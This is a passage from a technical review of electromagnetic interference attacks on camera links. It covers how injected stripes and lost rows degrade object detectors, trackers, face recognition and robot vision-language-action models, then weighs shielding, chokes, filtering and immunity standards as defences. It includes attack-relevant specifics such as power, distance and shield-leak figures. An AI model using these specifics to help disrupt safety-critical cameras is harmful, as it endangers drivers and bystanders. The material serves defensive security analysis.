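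The facial-recognition study uses a simpler simulator that draws regular bars over a picture and does not model the phone's circuits. The researchers used it to narrow down which signals to try on the phone. The simulated bars were more uniform than the real ones, so training a face-recognition model on such pictures, as the researchers suggest, might teach it to ignore only regular bars and not the irregular ones that a real transmitter produces.

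## What the damaged images do to vision models

Nearly all published figures for the harm to vision models describe untargeted attacks, in which any hidden, created or altered object counts as a success. Many of these figures come from tests on images to which researchers added stripes in software.

### One stripe on a real camera

The earliest figures date from 2023 and come from physical attacks. Jiang and colleagues displayed 100 driving photographs on a monitor, filmed them with a Raspberry Pi and two dashboard cameras, and used interference to put one colour stripe of varying height and width in each picture. They ran four detectors on the images, all designed between 2015 and 2020, so the results apply to an older generation of models.

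| Detector | Any error | Hiding | Creating | Altering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 82.7% | 69.4% | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| YOLOv4 | 85.7% | 69.4% | 50.9% | 23.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.4% | 78.5% | 67.4% | 28.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.5% | 91.5% | 80.4% | 42.4% |

Altering was the rarest error with every detector. It occurs when the detector finds the object in almost the same place but assigns it to a different class, and most stripes disrupt both locating and classifying or neither. Average success rates varied little between cameras, from 89.7 to 90.6 per cent.

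A similar test used 100 pictures of people, three other cameras and two face-detection systems. The attack succeeded in 80.4 per cent of cases against FaceNet and 76.3 per cent against RetinaFace, mostly by hiding faces. An attack counted as a success only if it changed the number of faces detected, so one that hid a real face and created a false one did not count. In some cases, the recognition software matched a false face to a person enrolled in its database.

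For objects, by contrast, an attack counts as successful if a single box changes, and Jiang and colleagues did not subtract the ordinary variation between clean photographs, which could be considerable. Suppose a picture contains 15 objects, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being detected differently in a second clean photograph. The chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 per cent, so more than half of such pictures would count as successful attacks even with the transmitter off.

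The success rate also can't rise much with worse damage when it is already high. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of stripes from one to ten in a separate test, it rose only from 93.1 to 97.3 per cent. Ten stripes probably do much more harm than one, but the rate counts each successful picture once, however great the harm.

### Why success rate and mAP disagree

Suppose ten pictures contain ten cars each, and a detector finds all 100 cars without a false alarm. Three different attacks would score as follows:

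| Effect of the attack | Success rate | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Hides one car in each of nine pictures | 90% | 0.91 |
| Hides all ten cars in each of three pictures | 30% | 0.70 |
| Adds one false car to every picture, with less confidence than any real car | 100% | 1.00 |

The attack with the lowest success rate hides the most cars, while the one with a perfect success rate leaves mAP unchanged because the model ranks all 100 real cars above the first false one. However, an attack that leaves mAP at 0.91 can still be dangerous if the one car missing from each of the nine pictures is the car directly ahead.

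The physical tests in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* used both measures. The researchers scored the detectors on people, cars, trucks and buses, and manually removed any errors they did not attribute to the attack. They tested each detector as published, then again after fine-tuning it (training it further) on clean pictures from the same two sets.

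| Detector | Pictures | As published: mAP | Success rate | Fine-tuned: mAP | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoor | 0.160 → 0.109 | 65.1% | 0.676 → 0.505 | 27.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | Monitor | 0.254 → 0.160 | 76.7% | 0.699 → 0.428 | 41.2% |
| YOLOv8 | Outdoor | 0.269 → 0.210 | 85.2% | 0.680 → 0.311 | 59.6% |
| YOLOv8 | Monitor | 0.285 → 0.268 | 86.7% | 0.819 → 0.373 | 61.2% |
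| Co-DETR | Outdoor | 0.316 → 0.268 | 41.5% | 0.903 → 0.884 | 5.3% |
| Co-DETR | Monitor | 0.324 → 0.318 | 34% | 0.891 → 0.877 | 7.1% |

Faster R-CNN's success rate on the monitor pictures, which come from the *GlitchHiker* tests, is 76.7 per cent, compared with 98.5 per cent in the original study. The figures cover different selections of pictures and classes, but the stricter way of counting probably explains much of the gap.

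Fine-tuning made YOLOv8 safer as measured by the attack's success rate, but much more vulnerable as measured by loss of mAP. As published, the model lost only 6 per cent of its mAP on the monitor pictures, although the attack succeeded in 86.7 per cent of cases. After fine-tuning, the success rate fell to 61.2 per cent, but the loss of mAP grew to 54 per cent. Part of the increase arises because the published model's mAP was only 0.285 before the attack, which left little room for it to fall.

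The attack hardly affected Co-DETR, a transformer-based detector, after fine-tuning, and the researchers suggest that its design makes it robust. The fine-tuned success rates correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of all 94 outdoor and all 85 monitor pictures (5.3 per cent is 5 out of 94, for example), so the test included every attacked picture. Fine-tuning, however, used clean photographs of the same scenes. Unless the researchers held back each scene in turn, which they do not mention, Co-DETR may have memorised where the objects were, an advantage that a detector in a moving car would not have.

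### Simulated stripes in five tasks

The 2026 version of the simulation study covers more kinds of model. Zhang and colleagues started with pictures from public datasets and used their simulator, rather than a transmitter, to add 1 to 20 stripes to each.

| Task | Measure | Without attack → with simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | mAP50 | YOLOv8 0.70 → 0.57; Mask R-CNN 0.69 → 0.34; DETR 0.63 → 0.31 |
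| Outlining objects | mAP50 | RTMDet 0.60 → 0.54; SOLOv2 0.53 → 0.27; Mask R-CNN 0.53 → 0.25 |
| Classifying whole pictures | Accuracy | ResNet50 0.71 → 0.49; Inception v3 0.68 → 0.57; ViT 0.70 → 0.55 |
| Face recognition | Genuine matches accepted | FaceNet 0.45 → 0.35; ArcFace 0.84 → 0.77; AdaFace 0.87 → 0.81 |
| Depth estimation | SSIM | BTS 0.93 → 0.91; DPT 0.93 → 0.92; Depth Anything 0.94 → 0.94 |

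Classifiers lost between 16 and 31 per cent of their accuracy. Models that detect or outline objects generally lost more, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to having to locate objects as well as name them. Losses also varied widely among models for the same task. Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN to outline objects too, lost about half its score in both tasks, while RTMDet lost a tenth.

The ranking of designs also differs between studies. YOLOv8 was the most robust of the three detectors here but lost the most after fine-tuning in the physical tests. DETR, which uses a transformer as Co-DETR does, lost half its score. These results do not support choosing a transformer, or any other broad design, as protection against stripes.

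Unlike the figures in *GlitchHiker*, the face figures give the share of photograph pairs showing the same person that a system accepts when its threshold lets through one false match in 10,000. A recogniser can do fairly well on this test even if stripes often prevent a separate detector from finding the face.

Depth estimation appears almost immune partly because of how it is scored. Zhang and colleagues note that the evaluation uses the true depth data to mask the model's predictions. The true depths in this dataset, KITTI, come from a laser scanner, which gives no reading for many pixels. If the mask makes those pixels identical in both depth maps, they raise the similarity score (SSIM) however wrong the model was there. SSIM also does not express the error in metres, so a reader cannot tell from a score of 0.92 whether a car 20 metres away appears to be at 30.

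### Road scenes

In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025), Liao, Yan and colleagues added simulated stripes to 10,000 driving photographs from the BDD100K dataset. They tested three models that each detect vehicles and mark the road surface where the car may drive at the same time. They evaluated the second task using mean IoU, which measures how well the marked areas overlap with the true ones. The table gives the average loss for the three models.

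| Stripes | Detection, highway | Detection, city street | Drivable area, highway | Drivable area, city street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 22% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| 7–12 | 53% | 36% | 8% | 7% |
| 13–20 | 71% | 59% | 14% | 13% |

The models performed worst on highway scenes. Liao and colleagues suggest that cluttered city streets force the models to rely on finer details, which makes them less sensitive to stripes. Vehicles on a highway may also be farther away and so occupy fewer pixels, which would make them easier to hide. Comparing vehicles that appear the same size in the images could distinguish between the two explanations.

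Differences between types of weather were smaller and less certain. The researchers divided the pictures at random into four groups, one for each of three attack levels and one with no attack, so each comparison is between different pictures. Each group has only about 185 of the 738 rainy pictures.

One of the three models, A-YOLOM, builds on YOLOv8. If the number of stripes were spread evenly from 1 to 20, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests, A-YOLOM's results across the weather categories would imply an average loss of about 39 per cent, twice that of YOLOv8. Both the simulators and the pictures differ, and a detector's loss on general photographs may not reliably predict its loss on the road.

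The drivable-area scores fell much less, partly because a road is a large object and most of it remains recognisable. But a small error can matter a great deal in the wrong place. In some pictures, the model marked the oncoming lane as drivable, and in others it left out much of the car's own lane. An error in the oncoming lane lowers mean IoU no more than an error of the same area at the edge of the road. Liao and colleagues did not connect the models to a car's planning software, so the study does not show how often such errors would change the steering.

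### Following people through a video

A tracker has to recognise the same person from one frame to the next. The trackers in *Out of Sight, Out of Track* keep a compact record of each person's appearance and movement and update it with every frame. A damaged frame can therefore corrupt the record that the tracker uses for later, undamaged frames.

The study scores trackers with HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy), which combines the accuracy of detection (DetA) with the accuracy of keeping identities (AssA). At a given overlap threshold,

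HOTA = √(DetA · AssA)

The researchers optimised simulated stripes to disrupt five trackers on two sets of pedestrian videos. On the first set, the overall tracking score (HOTA) of a tracker called MOTR fell from 58.6 to 42.8 out of 100. Its detection score fell only from 49.9 to 47.9, but its identity score fell from 70.4 to 39.4. It still found most of the people but no longer kept track of who was who. The other four trackers lost 6 to 9 HOTA points on both sets.

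Each stripe pattern lasted three frames. In one example, the stripes appeared at frame 10, and MOTR had still not recovered the original identities at frame 25. Tests on single images cannot detect these lasting identity errors, so they may underestimate the effect of a short burst on a system that depends on tracking.

However, an optimisation program with full access to the tracker's internal calculations adjusted these stripes in up to 100 steps. The published comparison is between the optimised stripes and clean video, so it does not show how much damage ordinary, uncontrolled stripes would do.

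### Robot arms

Zhang and colleagues also cite attack success rates of 0.8 to 84 per cent for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. The original study, *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), instead reports these results as task completion rates. Subtracting those rates from 100 gives the cited range.

The reported attack success rates, which range from 0.8 to 84 per cent, count every failed task as caused by the attack. The 84 per cent comes from OpenVLA, a model that completed 16 per cent of long tasks under attack. It completed only 53.7 per cent without an attack, so the stripes account for about 38 percentage points. The 0.8 per cent comes from π0, which completed 99.2 per cent of one set of tasks with stripes and 96.8 per cent without them. The slightly better result under attack was presumably due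 to chance.

Lu and colleagues tested four models in a simulator and then on a real robot arm with two cameras. The simulator figures below are averages over four sets of tasks at medium attack strength. They simulated a mixed frame with truncation, which removes a fifth of the rows, moves the rows below up and fills the gap at the bottom with a copy of the last rows.

| Model | Simulator: clean | Stripes | Truncation | Real arm: clean | Stripes | Truncation |
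|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77% | 43% | 4% | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 96% | 75% | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| π0 | 94% | 92% | 84% | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| π0-fast | 86% | 84% | 81% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With stripes, the performance of OpenVLA-OFT and π0-fast hardly dropped in the simulator, but both models failed every trial on the real arm. This contradicts the strong agreement that Lu and colleagues see between the simulated and physical results. The difference between simulator and arm is large even allowing for the small number of trials, since a model with a true success rate of 26 per cent would fail ten times in a row only one time in 20.

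The simulated stripes may have been too mild. According to the extended version by Lu and colleagues, the program only recolours horizontal bands without moving any rows, whereas real interference also shifts rows and can mix frames. The models on the real arm may also have been more fragile, because the researchers had adapted them to it with just one hour of recorded movements. A projected light pattern did little harm to three of the models in the simulator, but it also ruined almost every real trial. That favours the second explanation, though both may be true.

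In the physical failures, grippers dropped objects, and the arm hit its surroundings, picked up the wrong item or moved erratically.

### Lost pixels and wrong colours

A row drop removes part of the scene and also gives the rows below it the wrong colours. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-ESIA*, tried to find out which does more harm. They wrote the total loss of performance as

Degradation = f(R) + g(R)

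where R is the set of lost rows, f the effect of the missing pixels and g the effect of the colour stripes. They took 495 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for classifiers, and removed between 10 and 50 per cent of the rows at random. One version of each picture kept the right colours and another had stripes. They then ran both versions through a single classifier, a vision transformer.

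Wrong colours accounted for about 74 per cent of the lost accuracy. For example, if missing rows alone had lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points, and missing rows with stripes had lowered it by 50, the colours would account for the other 37, or 74 per cent of the total. This calculation attributes any interaction between the two effects to colour. Measuring that interaction would have required a third version, with stripes but no missing rows.

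The road-scene study nearly provides that version. Its simulator exchanges colour values within a stripe but removes no rows, and vehicle detection still fell by up to 71 per cent. Wrong colours and the sharp edges around them can therefore cause severe damage on their own. In a real attack with few lost rows, colour probably accounts for more than 74 per cent of the harm to a classifier. Even twenty stripes remove only about 8 per cent of the rows in a 480-row picture, less than the smallest loss that Kang and colleagues tested.

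Robots may be different, since truncation harmed all four robot models in the simulator more than stripes did. A classifier can still recognise a cup that has moved up the picture, but a gripper that reaches for the wrong place will miss it. The relative importance of colour and lost rows therefore depends on how precisely the model must locate an object.

In the outdoor tests in *Understanding Impacts*, Faster R-CNN under attack often proposed no regions around small people and cars, so its second stage had nothing to classify. After fine-tuning, YOLOv8 reported 34 trucks that were not there, while the other two detectors reported none. A map of the image areas that influenced YOLOv8's decision suggests that it mistook large discoloured areas for parts of trucks.

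Liao and colleagues produced similar maps for drivable areas. With a few stripes, the model relied less on the correct parts of the road and more on irrelevant ones. With more stripes, the map for one picture became more like the original again. They speculate that the disturbances in different parts of the model partly cancelled each other out, but a single picture is weak evidence for that.

Kang and colleagues also tested a simple repair that fills each missing pixel with the median of the surrounding three-by-three block. This partly restored accuracy when a moderate number of rows were lost. Much of the benefit probably comes from inserting a row where one was lost, which returns every row below it to its proper position and colour.

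The repair works less well as losses grow, because the rows above and below a missing row are more likely to be missing too. If 10 per cent of rows are lost at random, the chance that both neighbours of a missing row are also missing is about 1 per cent. If 50 per cent are lost, it is 25 per cent. The repair also requires knowing which rows are missing. Kang and colleagues knew because they had removed the rows themselves, but the Raspberry Pi driver does not pass this information on. According to Zhang and colleagues, a later version of the work, which deliberately discards part of the picture, preserves at least about 80 per cent of a model's original performance.

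### Retraining on attacked images

A developer can train the model on damaged pictures instead of repairing them. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard detection dataset, and used 700 for training and 300 for testing. They trained one copy of each detector on clean pictures and another on pictures with simulated stripes. They scored the detectors by mAP50:95.

| Detector | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures | Attacked, after training on clean pictures | Attacked, after training on attacked pictures |
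|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| YOLOX | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Retraining helped all three models, but each recovered only about a fifth to a third of what it had lost. The copies trained on clean pictures show how much of the change came from extra training alone. DETR did worse after extra training on clean pictures, and its score was 0.09 higher when the extra training used attacked pictures instead. For Faster R-CNN, the difference was only 0.02, which could be chance with 300 test pictures.

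The researchers trained and tested these models only on synthetic images, and they acknowledge that the gain may not carry over to real attacks. A model could learn patterns specific to the simulator, which never drops adjacent rows. The researchers already had real attacked images from validating the simulator, so a first test on real images would have needed little new equipment. They also don't report the retrained models' scores on clean images, which a manufacturer would want to see in case retraining lowers accuracy on them.

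Lu and colleagues mixed images from six simulated camera attacks into their robot models' training data, at a rate of 30 per cent. OpenVLA's average success rate without an attack fell by about 3 percentage points, and the other models' rates fell less or not at all. Under simulated stripes, OpenVLA's success rate rose from 43 to 62 per cent. Under truncation, it rose only from 4 to 16 per cent, while OpenVLA-OFT's rose from 75 to 93 per cent. The researchers ran these trials only in simulation and did not repeat them on the real arm, where the attacks had done far more damage.

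### Why targeted attacks remain hard

The high success rates for untargeted attacks are weak evidence that an attacker can choose the result. In *GlitchHiker*, 27.8 per cent of attacks altered an object, but this figure includes any object and any wrong label. The chance that a random stripe makes a model label one particular traffic light as a stop sign must be far smaller.

The stripes give the attacker little control. In a 480-row picture, the upper and lower edges of a single stripe can be placed in about 115,000 ways, but the stripe always crosses the full width and exchanges colours in the same way. An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian on the left also disturbs the cars at the same height on the right. Zhang and colleagues note in the rainbow study that CCD cameras are more exposed in this respect, because interference can change their pixels individually.

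Jiang and colleagues used pictures of the target object to produce errors of their choosing on a real camera, but an attacker in the field would usually lack such pictures. A second camera beside the target camera would not record quite the same image, and differences in exposure and sensitivity can be enough to change the detector's response.

Calculating the pattern also takes too long for a moving scene. The optimisation in *Out of Sight, Out of Track* needs about 3 seconds per frame on a powerful graphics card. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers 90 frames in that time, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 42 metres. Faster hardware or a pattern prepared in advance could shorten the delay, but a prepared pattern would have to work despite changes in distance, angle and light.

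A fixed camera pointed at a doorway is easier to attack than a camera in a car, because the background hardly changes and the attacker can practise on a copy of the scene. But if the stripe drifts, the attack becomes untargeted again, and the model may make a different mistake in each frame.

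## Shielding, cabling and immunity testing

Retraining and image repair deal with pictures that interference has already damaged. Shields, chokes and better cables keep the interference off the wires, and they work with any vision model. Jiang and colleagues call a shield around the transmission lines the first and most effective defence, but found the shielding in the cameras they attacked weaker than they had expected. They tested only the manufacturers' shielding, so their results don't show how well a good shield would work. The eavesdropping experiments described earlier suggest that many manufacturers use very little shielding, since dashboard and home security cameras tend to have cheap unshielded cables.

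### What a decibel of shielding is worth

Engineers express shielding effectiveness in decibels:

SE = 20 · log₁₀(E₀ / E₁)

E₀ is the field at the cable without the shield, and E₁ is the field with it. A 20 dB shield cuts the field tenfold. The field grows with the square root of the transmitted power, so the attacker needs a hundred times the power for the same effect.

An attacker can also compensate by moving closer. Suppose, as before, that 3 watts is just enough to cause stripes from 15 centimetres. The last two columns of the table show how close the same transmitter must be if the field falls with the cube of the distance, as it does near a small antenna, or in inverse proportion to the distance, as it does far away.

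| Shielding | Power needed at 15 cm | Reach of 3 W, cube law | Reach of 3 W, simple proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 W | 15 cm | 15 cm |
| 10 dB | 30 W | 10 cm | 4.7 cm |
| 20 dB | 300 W | 7 cm | 1.5 cm |
| 40 dB | 30 kW | 3.2 cm | 0.15 cm |

A 20 dB shield therefore rules out most attacks from a distance, but an attacker who can touch the casing may still succeed. *Brokenwire* (2022), which describes a radio attack on electric-vehicle charging, calls shielding an arms race because it weakens a signal but never blocks it completely. At a fixed distance, the defender has the advantage. Increasing the shielding from 20 to 40 dB may take only a thicker layer or a better seam, while the attacker has to increase the power from 300 watts to 30 kilowatts.

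Shielding makes charging cables heavier and stiffer, and retrofitting means replacing a cable that costs about $1,200. *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (2022) also raises the problem of added weight and size for medical implants and aircraft. A camera's ribbon cable needs very little shielding material, but the shield makes it harder to bend. A metal layer close to the wires also increases their capacitance, which lowers the impedance of each pair. At gigabit rates, an impedance mismatch reflects part of the signal back along the cable, so the manufacturer has to redesign the cable around its shield.

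### Where shields leak

In the eavesdropping experiments, wrapping a Raspberry Pi cable in conductive fabric weakened its emissions by about 10 dB, and aluminium foil weakened them by 14 dB. A passive shield works about equally well in both directions, so these wrappings should reduce interference entering the cable by a similar amount at the same frequency. A closed layer of foil should have blocked much more than 14 dB. Household foil is typically 16 micrometres thick, which absorbs about 15 dB at 85 MHz and more at higher frequencies, and reflection should add tens of decibels. Most of the remaining signal therefore probably escaped at the connectors, where the wrapping ended.

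A poor ground connection can remove much of a shield's benefit. A 2-centimetre wire connecting the shield to the circuit board has an inductance of roughly 20 nanohenries, which gives it an impedance of 11 ohms at 85 MHz. An interference current of 10 milliamps in the shield then produces about 110 millivolts between the shield and ground, and some of that voltage couples into the wires inside. A shield that touches the metal connector shell all the way round avoids most of this.

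Every unshielded wire that enters a shielded enclosure can carry interference inside. *Assault and Battery* (2023), a study of attacks on power converters, points out that a signal can couple onto a wire outside the shield and travel along it through the hole. In measurements on a medical scanner reported in *Electromagnetic Noise Characterization and Suppression in Low-Field MRI Systems* (2025), removing the shield from one radio-frequency cable clearly raised the noise. When the researchers instead disconnected the gradient coils, which had been bringing in most of the interference, leaving the scanner's inner shield ungrounded did not significantly increase the noise.

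Interference can enter a camera through its power lead even when the data cable is well shielded. *PowerRadio* attributes its attacks on sensors partly to the lack of shielding between ground and data wires.

Zhang and colleagues, in their simulation study, name the lens opening as another weak point. A common rule of thumb for the shielding that remains when a metal wall has an opening of length L is

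SE ≈ 20 · log₁₀(λ / 2L)

where λ is the wavelength. A lens opening of 1 centimetre leaves about 45 dB at 85 MHz and 24 dB at 1 gigahertz. A badly joined seam of 10 centimetres leaves only 25 dB at 85 MHz and less than 4 dB at 1 gigahertz. The lens is therefore often less of a problem than the joints in the casing, especially if it sits in a metal tube, which attenuates the field further. The rule assumes a distant source, however, and an antenna held against the opening can do better.

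Measurements of imperfect shields are scarce even in ordinary circuit design. *Electromagnetic Investigation of Crosstalk in Bent Microstrip Lines* (2025) reports the first measurement of how a partial shield, or one with a hole, affects interference between two bent microstrip lines on a circuit board.

### The same camera with and without a shield

The best way to test a shield is to measure the same device with and without it. In *First results of the CERN Resonant WISP Search (CROWS)* (2013), physicists placed a microwave source inside an enclosure and compared the field at fixed points outside with the lid open and closed. Their probe also located the shield's weak spots.

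An observatory made a similar comparison with a camera. *The 64 Mpixel wide field imager for the Wendelstein 2m Telescope* (Kosyra, Gössl and colleagues, 2014) describes a CCD camera that has to work in a field of about 20 volts per metre from a nearby radio transmitter. The team enclosed the camera in aluminium sheets, with conductive glue and seals at the joints. The only wires that enter are shielded and filtered power lines, and the data leave through an optical fibre, which does not pick up radio interference. The table gives the readout noise in electrons per pixel.

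| Readout | On site, without covers | On site, with covers | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 12.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Slow | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Independent sources of noise add as squares, so in fast readout interference contributed √(12.4² − 7.8²), or 9.6 electrons, without the covers and √(8.0² − 7.8²), or 1.8 electrons, with them. The covers therefore reduced the interference by about 15 dB. The true reduction could be much larger, because the difference between 8.0 and 7.8 is within the camera's normal variation. Without the covers, the motor controllers for the filters and guide cameras did not work at all.

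In the attacks on sealed CCD cameras described earlier, the researchers also added metal plates, conductive fibres, sponges or foil to the intact casings and measured how much the injected pattern still changed the picture's brightness. Metal plates helped most and sponges least, but no material eliminated the effect.

Both comparisons concern CCD sensors, where the interference altered pixel values. Neither counted lost rows on a digital camera link, and none of the attacks on CMOS cameras described so far included such a test. The test would be simple to run. A researcher could fix the antenna in place, raise the power until the receiver reports its first checksum errors, then add the shield and repeat. If the threshold rose from 1 watt to 50 watts, the shield would provide 17 dB of protection against that source.

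### Shorter runs, balanced pairs and chokes

Shortening a cable reduces the area of the loop that picks up the magnetic field, but the cable tests by Zhang and colleagues showed that this does not always reduce the interference. Moving the cable closer to the grounded metal of the circuit board may be more reliable. Reducing the gap from 5 mm to 0.5 mm cuts the loop area to a tenth. In the earlier example, this would lower the voltage from 430 mV to 43 mV, the same reduction as a 20 dB shield would give. The voltage would still exceed the 25 mV of alternating common-mode noise that Efinix allows at the receiver.

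If the sensor and processor are on the same board, the manufacturer can bury the traces between two grounded layers and place grounded vias along them. Like any shield, this weakens the interference but does not eliminate it. It also constrains the mechanical design, because the lens has to sit next to the processor.

Balanced pairs cancel interference only if their two wires match closely, which becomes harder as data rates rise. If one wire is 5 millimetres longer than the other, its half of the signal arrives about 30 picoseconds late. That delay is 3 per cent of the duration of a bit at 1 gigabit per second, and 27 per cent at 9 gigabits per second.

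A common-mode choke passes both wires through one magnetic core. The data currents flow in opposite directions, so their magnetic fields cancel and the choke hardly affects the signal. The fields from interference that flows in the same direction in both wires add up, so the choke impedes that current. A 90-ohm choke in a path that otherwise has an impedance of 50 ohms would reduce the interfering current by 6 to 9 dB.

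That gain is modest, and a choke does not block interference that differs between the wires or enters after the choke. Because its two windings never match perfectly, the choke also slightly weakens fast data signals and converts some common-mode noise into a voltage difference between the wires. In D-PHY's low-power state, each wire carries its own signal, and a choke can distort these signals because it opposes any current that is not balanced by an opposite current in the other wire.

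### Interference inside the signal band

Filters work well when the signal is much lower in frequency than the interference. The power converters in *Assault and Battery* use feedback signals of about 100 kHz, so a low-pass filter can remove radio interference and leave the feedback intact. On a camera link running at 1 gigabit per second, alternating ones and zeros form a 500 MHz wave, and longer runs of equal bits contain much lower frequencies. Interference at 85 MHz falls within this range, so a low-pass filter that removed it would also destroy the data. A narrow-band filter would not help much either, since Zhang and colleagues caused stripes at all 16 frequencies they tried.

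An adaptive filter measures the surrounding radio signal and subtracts its estimated effect. *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* describes a proposal to use one on sensor readings. On a camera link, removing 90 per cent of an 85 MHz wave would require a copy timed to within about 0.2 nanoseconds, and the filter would have to adjust whenever the attacker changed the signal.

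Filtering is more promising before the sensor's converter, where it could stop interference from altering pixel values. The researchers who attacked the 15 CCD cameras recommend it, but the benefit depends on how fast the sensor measures pixels. The CCD in the earlier example has 27 nanoseconds per pixel. A simple filter that lets the voltage settle to ten-bit accuracy in that time has a cut-off near 41 MHz and still passes 43 per cent of an 85 MHz wave. A CMOS sensor has about 35 microseconds per row, so it could in principle use a filter with a far lower cut-off. But if a component before the filter turns the radio wave into a slow voltage shift, the filter lets that shift through.

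### The links used in cars

GMSL, FPD-Link and MIPI A-PHY carry camera data through a car over cables of roughly 15 metres. All three can use a shielded twisted pair or a coaxial cable, in which a tube-shaped outer conductor surrounds the signal wire. A bare ribbon cable has neither form of protection.

Engineers measure a cable shield's effectiveness by its transfer impedance, the voltage induced inside each metre of cable per ampere of interference current on the outside. If it is 0.1 ohms per metre, 100 mA along one metre of cable induces 10 mV. That is small compared with the 200 mV of a typical D-PHY bit, but a long cable weakens the signal. After a loss of 20 dB, a 400 mV signal arrives at 40 mV, so a longer cable needs a better shield to withstand the same attack.

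Coaxial cable relies entirely on its shield for protection against interference, because its two conductors are not balanced. A shielded twisted pair still has some protection if the shield is imperfect. Many car cameras also receive their power through the coaxial cable, so noise from the supply can reach the data signal unless filters separate power and signal.

The MIPI Alliance designed A-PHY for a packet error rate of one in 10¹⁹, partly through retransmission. That target applies to the noise levels in the specification and does not predict the error rate near an attacker's transmitter. None of the camera attacks described so far targeted any of these links. There is good reason to expect that their construction makes them harder to disturb than a bare ribbon cable, but independent tests have not yet shown by how much.

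Even a very robust cable does not protect the short stretch of CSI-2 inside the camera module. This stretch may be only a few centimetres of circuit-board trace in a metal housing, which is much better protected than the ribbon cables on the test benches. A fair test of a car camera would therefore target the module and the cable separately.

### Why passing an immunity test is not enough

Products sold in most large markets must meet rules on electromagnetic compatibility, but meeting them does not show that a camera is safe from attack. The main immunity standard for consumer multimedia equipment is CISPR 35, published in Europe as EN 55035. IEC's *Electromagnetic compatibility of multimedia equipment* (2016) gives its aim as ensuring that equipment will "operate as intended in its environment", and that environment does not include a transmitter held against the casing.

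According to IB-Lenhardt's *EN 55035 (CISPR 35)*, equipment in the radiated test must withstand 3 V/m from 80 MHz to 1 GHz, with further tests at higher frequencies. The antenna usually stands 3 metres away. The equipment passes if it keeps working as intended during exposure, at a performance level the manufacturer may specify. The test does not require running an object detector on the images.

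Below 80 MHz, testers following the standard instead apply a voltage to the cables that leave the product. Interference Technology's *CISPR 35 Published* gives this voltage as 3 volts up to 10 MHz, falling to 1 volt at 30 MHz. The ribbon between sensor and processor is inside the casing, so the test reaches it only indirectly. Zhang and colleagues saw stripes at 16 frequencies, 11 of them below 80 MHz, where no test antenna directs a field at the camera. iTeh Standards' overview of a draft revision, *Electromagnetic compatibility of multimedia equipment* (2025), lists the same two kinds of test.

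Vehicles face stricter limits. Under the version of UNECE's *Regulation No 10* (2012) that took effect in 2011, a vehicle must withstand 30 volts per metre over at least 90 per cent of the range from 20 to 2,000 MHz, and at least 25 over the rest. The test antenna stands at least 2 metres from the vehicle. The vehicle fails if the field disturbs a function that affects safety. These include functions that directly control the vehicle or protect its occupants and other road users, according to the EMC Shop's *UN ECE Regulation 10*. A camera that helps the vehicle brake would fall under these rules, but a dashboard camera that only records probably would not.

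The next table compares these levels with a field measured in the facial-recognition study described earlier. Researchers measured it at the centre of the loop they used against a sealed phone. The magnetic fields in the first three rows assume a radio wave far from its source.

| Situation | Electric field | Magnetic field |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer test | 3 V/m | 0.01 µT |
| Observatory camera | 20 V/m | 0.07 µT |
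| Vehicle test | 30 V/m | 0.1 µT |
| Loop used against the phone | 192 V/m | 17.5 µT |

The loop's electric field was 64 times as strong as the consumer test's and about six times as strong as the vehicle test's. Its magnetic field was 1,750 times as strong as the consumer test's and 175 times as strong as the vehicle test's. A camera can therefore pass either test by a wide margin and still fail next to a small transmitter.

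The strength of the interference matters more here than its exact frequency. The standard consumer test raises the frequency in steps of at most 1 per cent, finer than the 5 MHz steps that Zhang and colleagues used, so it would reveal all but the sharpest resonances within its range. Timing is harder to cover, because a tester watching a live picture may overlook a fault that lasts for a single frame.

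Passing an immunity test provides some protection against distant attackers. An antenna that radiates equally in all directions needs 30 watts to produce a field of 3 volts per metre at 10 metres, and 3 kilowatts to produce 30 volts per metre. Within the tested frequencies, a weaker source at that distance should not disturb equipment that passed at those levels. A directional antenna needs less power to produce the same field, but the attacker still has to exceed the field strength used in the test.

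Zhang and colleagues write that earlier attacks succeeded even on systems that comply with the rules. This is probably true of the sealed products, which were on general sale, but *GlitchHiker* does not list the tests that each camera had passed. The abstract of *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) similarly states that its researchers disturbed the internal modules of lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, despite strict compatibility testing.

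Vehicle rules are still changing. According to Applus+ Laboratories' *Key Changes in ECE R.10 Revision 007* (2025), a revision that took effect in June 2025 adds component tests in a reverberation chamber, a metal room that exposes equipment to fields from many directions. A component is therefore less likely to pass only because the antenna was at a favourable angle. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 10* lists a proposal from March 2026 on vehicles with automated driving systems.

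Manufacturers can test at close range without waiting for new rules. ISO 11452-9, a test method for vehicle components, simulates a portable transmitter by placing an antenna a few centimetres away. Applying it to a camera while a computer counts damaged image rows would replicate the laboratory attacks much more closely than exposing the camera to a uniform field from several metres away.

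## Checksums, error handling and authentication on the link

An attacker close enough to overcome a shield can still change bits on the wires. How this affects the vision model depends on the checks built into the data and on how the receiver responds when a check fails.

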